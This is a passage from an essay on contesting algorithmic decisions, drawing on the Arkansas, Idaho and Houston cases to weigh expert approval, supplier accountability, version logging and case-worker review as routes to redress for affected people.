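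People can also win a legal challenge to an algorithm without an expert finding a fault in its formula. A Legal Aid lawyer recounts in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that Arkansas introduced an algorithm in 2016 to set hours of home care, and that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme faced cuts. The Associated Press (2018) reported that a judge ordered the state to stop using the algorithm because it had not given the public adequate notice. In May 2026, Legal Aid of Nebraska, the National Health Law Program and two other groups sued over an algorithm that cuts home care in Nebraska.

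### Approval before anyone is affected

In Idaho, experts got involved after thousands of people had lost part of their care. Under Grote and Paulo's medical model, experts would assess the AI model before it is used, as regulators assess medicines before doctors prescribe them. The developer submits the evidence, and the person affected doesn't have to ask for anything. She is assured that someone competent has checked the AI model, but she gets no explanation of her own case.

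An outside examiner might well have stopped the Idaho formula. An examiner could have found the discarded records and the strange regional differences, since the state had noticed both and still used the formula. But an examiner who approves a system can't catch a wrong record like Aisha's, and Huang and Grote object that relying on expert approval leaves people with no part in decisions about their own lives.

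The comparison with medicines also fails because a pill's ingredients stay the same, while suppliers update their software and the people it scores change. An approval would therefore have to name a particular version and expire when the supplier changed it or its error rates rose.

Brant Fries, the Michigan professor whose system Arkansas used, makes a blunter case for relying on experts. He agrees that most people can't easily understand the algorithm but doesn't see this as a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said in the article that IHPI published, and he argued that at some point people have to trust that "a bunch of smart people" chose well. Eppink, however, thinks a system isn't doing its job if nobody can make it intelligible to the people it affects.

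The washing machine is a poor comparison because its owner can see whether the clothes are clean, and can buy a different one if they aren't. Someone who gets fewer hours of care can tell that they aren't enough, but not whether the algorithm made a mistake or the state decided to spend less. Fries has a point about the alternative, though, because nobody can inspect how a nurse reaches a judgement. Arkansas said that the nurses' judgements the algorithm replaced had been open to favouritism, but critics replied that the state had shown no evidence of this.

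### When the organisation has nothing to hand over

All these arrangements depend on someone having the technical evidence, and in Houston the district didn't have it. SAS had refused to share the algorithm, and the district had never checked the scores or paid anyone else to do so. When teachers asked for the details, the district could truthfully reply that it didn't have them.

This problem has grown as organisations combine services from several suppliers. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published in November 2026 by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Piernot explains that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A lender might use one company's software, which calls another company's language model through a third company's cloud service. The lender's records often show the input and output but not the model version, the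 instructions the model received, the documents it looked up, or the thresholds and later processing that turned its output into a decision.

Suppose the fictional bank used such a system to refuse the applicant in March, and her case worker asks for a rerun in October. If the supplier has replaced the model in the meantime, the rerun tests a different model from the one that refused her. Neither an approval nor another refusal would prove whether the March decision was right. Experts cannot fix this afterwards, so someone has to record the version and settings when the system makes the decision, and the supplier has to keep that version available.

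The bank can demand this in its contract if it has enough bargaining power. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations using their systems, even though these organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. The committee calls for an AI bill and a new regulator, and wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent harm. EU law already goes some way towards this in credit scoring, as CK's claim against Dun & Bradstreet showed.

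The Houston court offered a simpler answer. It accepted that the teachers couldn't force SAS to reveal its secrets, but held that this secrecy didn't entitle the district to violate their rights. If a public agency makes such serious decisions with an algorithm that people can't properly challenge, it must drop the policy, and the company can keep its secrets. This gives agencies a strong reason to obtain the evidence before they buy. But the ruling rests on the US Constitution's limits on government, so it wouldn't bind a private bank.

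### What the person gives up

The most serious objection to this approach is that the person has to trust someone new. If an expert tells the applicant that the model treated her correctly, she will find that almost as hard to check as the bank's letter. An authority can also accept too little, as the one in Hesse did when it was satisfied with SCHUFA's general list of data types.

But an applicant can rely on an expert and still keep control. She can decide whether to start an inquiry and which suspicions to test. She can choose the expert, or at least use one the bank doesn't pay, and the expert can tell her in plain words what the tests were and how they came out. If the expert tells her, "I reran your application with the correct debt ratio and without the move, and the model approved it," she can use that finding without any mathematics, and a second expert with the same access can repeat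 the test. She can do much less with an assurance that the model meets all applicable standards.

Experts also need the power to act on what they find. In Idaho, people could appeal against their budgets, but according to Eppink, the officials who heard the appeals couldn't understand the formula either. They would say that questioning the result was beyond their authority and expertise. A right to human review does little to help people if the reviewer has neither the technical material nor permission to depart from the score.

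The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. Edwards and Veale would give more attention to agencies that act on users' behalf, which would at least let one expert's work serve many people. *Can large language models help solve the cost problem* (Munch and Bjerring, 2025) considers whether language models could make explanations cheaper. A language model could help a case worker read a file and decide which questions to ask, but the answers have to come from the model that made the decision.

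Many people also don't need an expert in machine learning. A case worker with no access to the model can help someone like Aisha, who only needs her record corrected. If agencies send such complaints to case workers, they can save their few specialists for problems like Idaho's formula, where one examination can help thousands of people who would never have found the mistake themselves.
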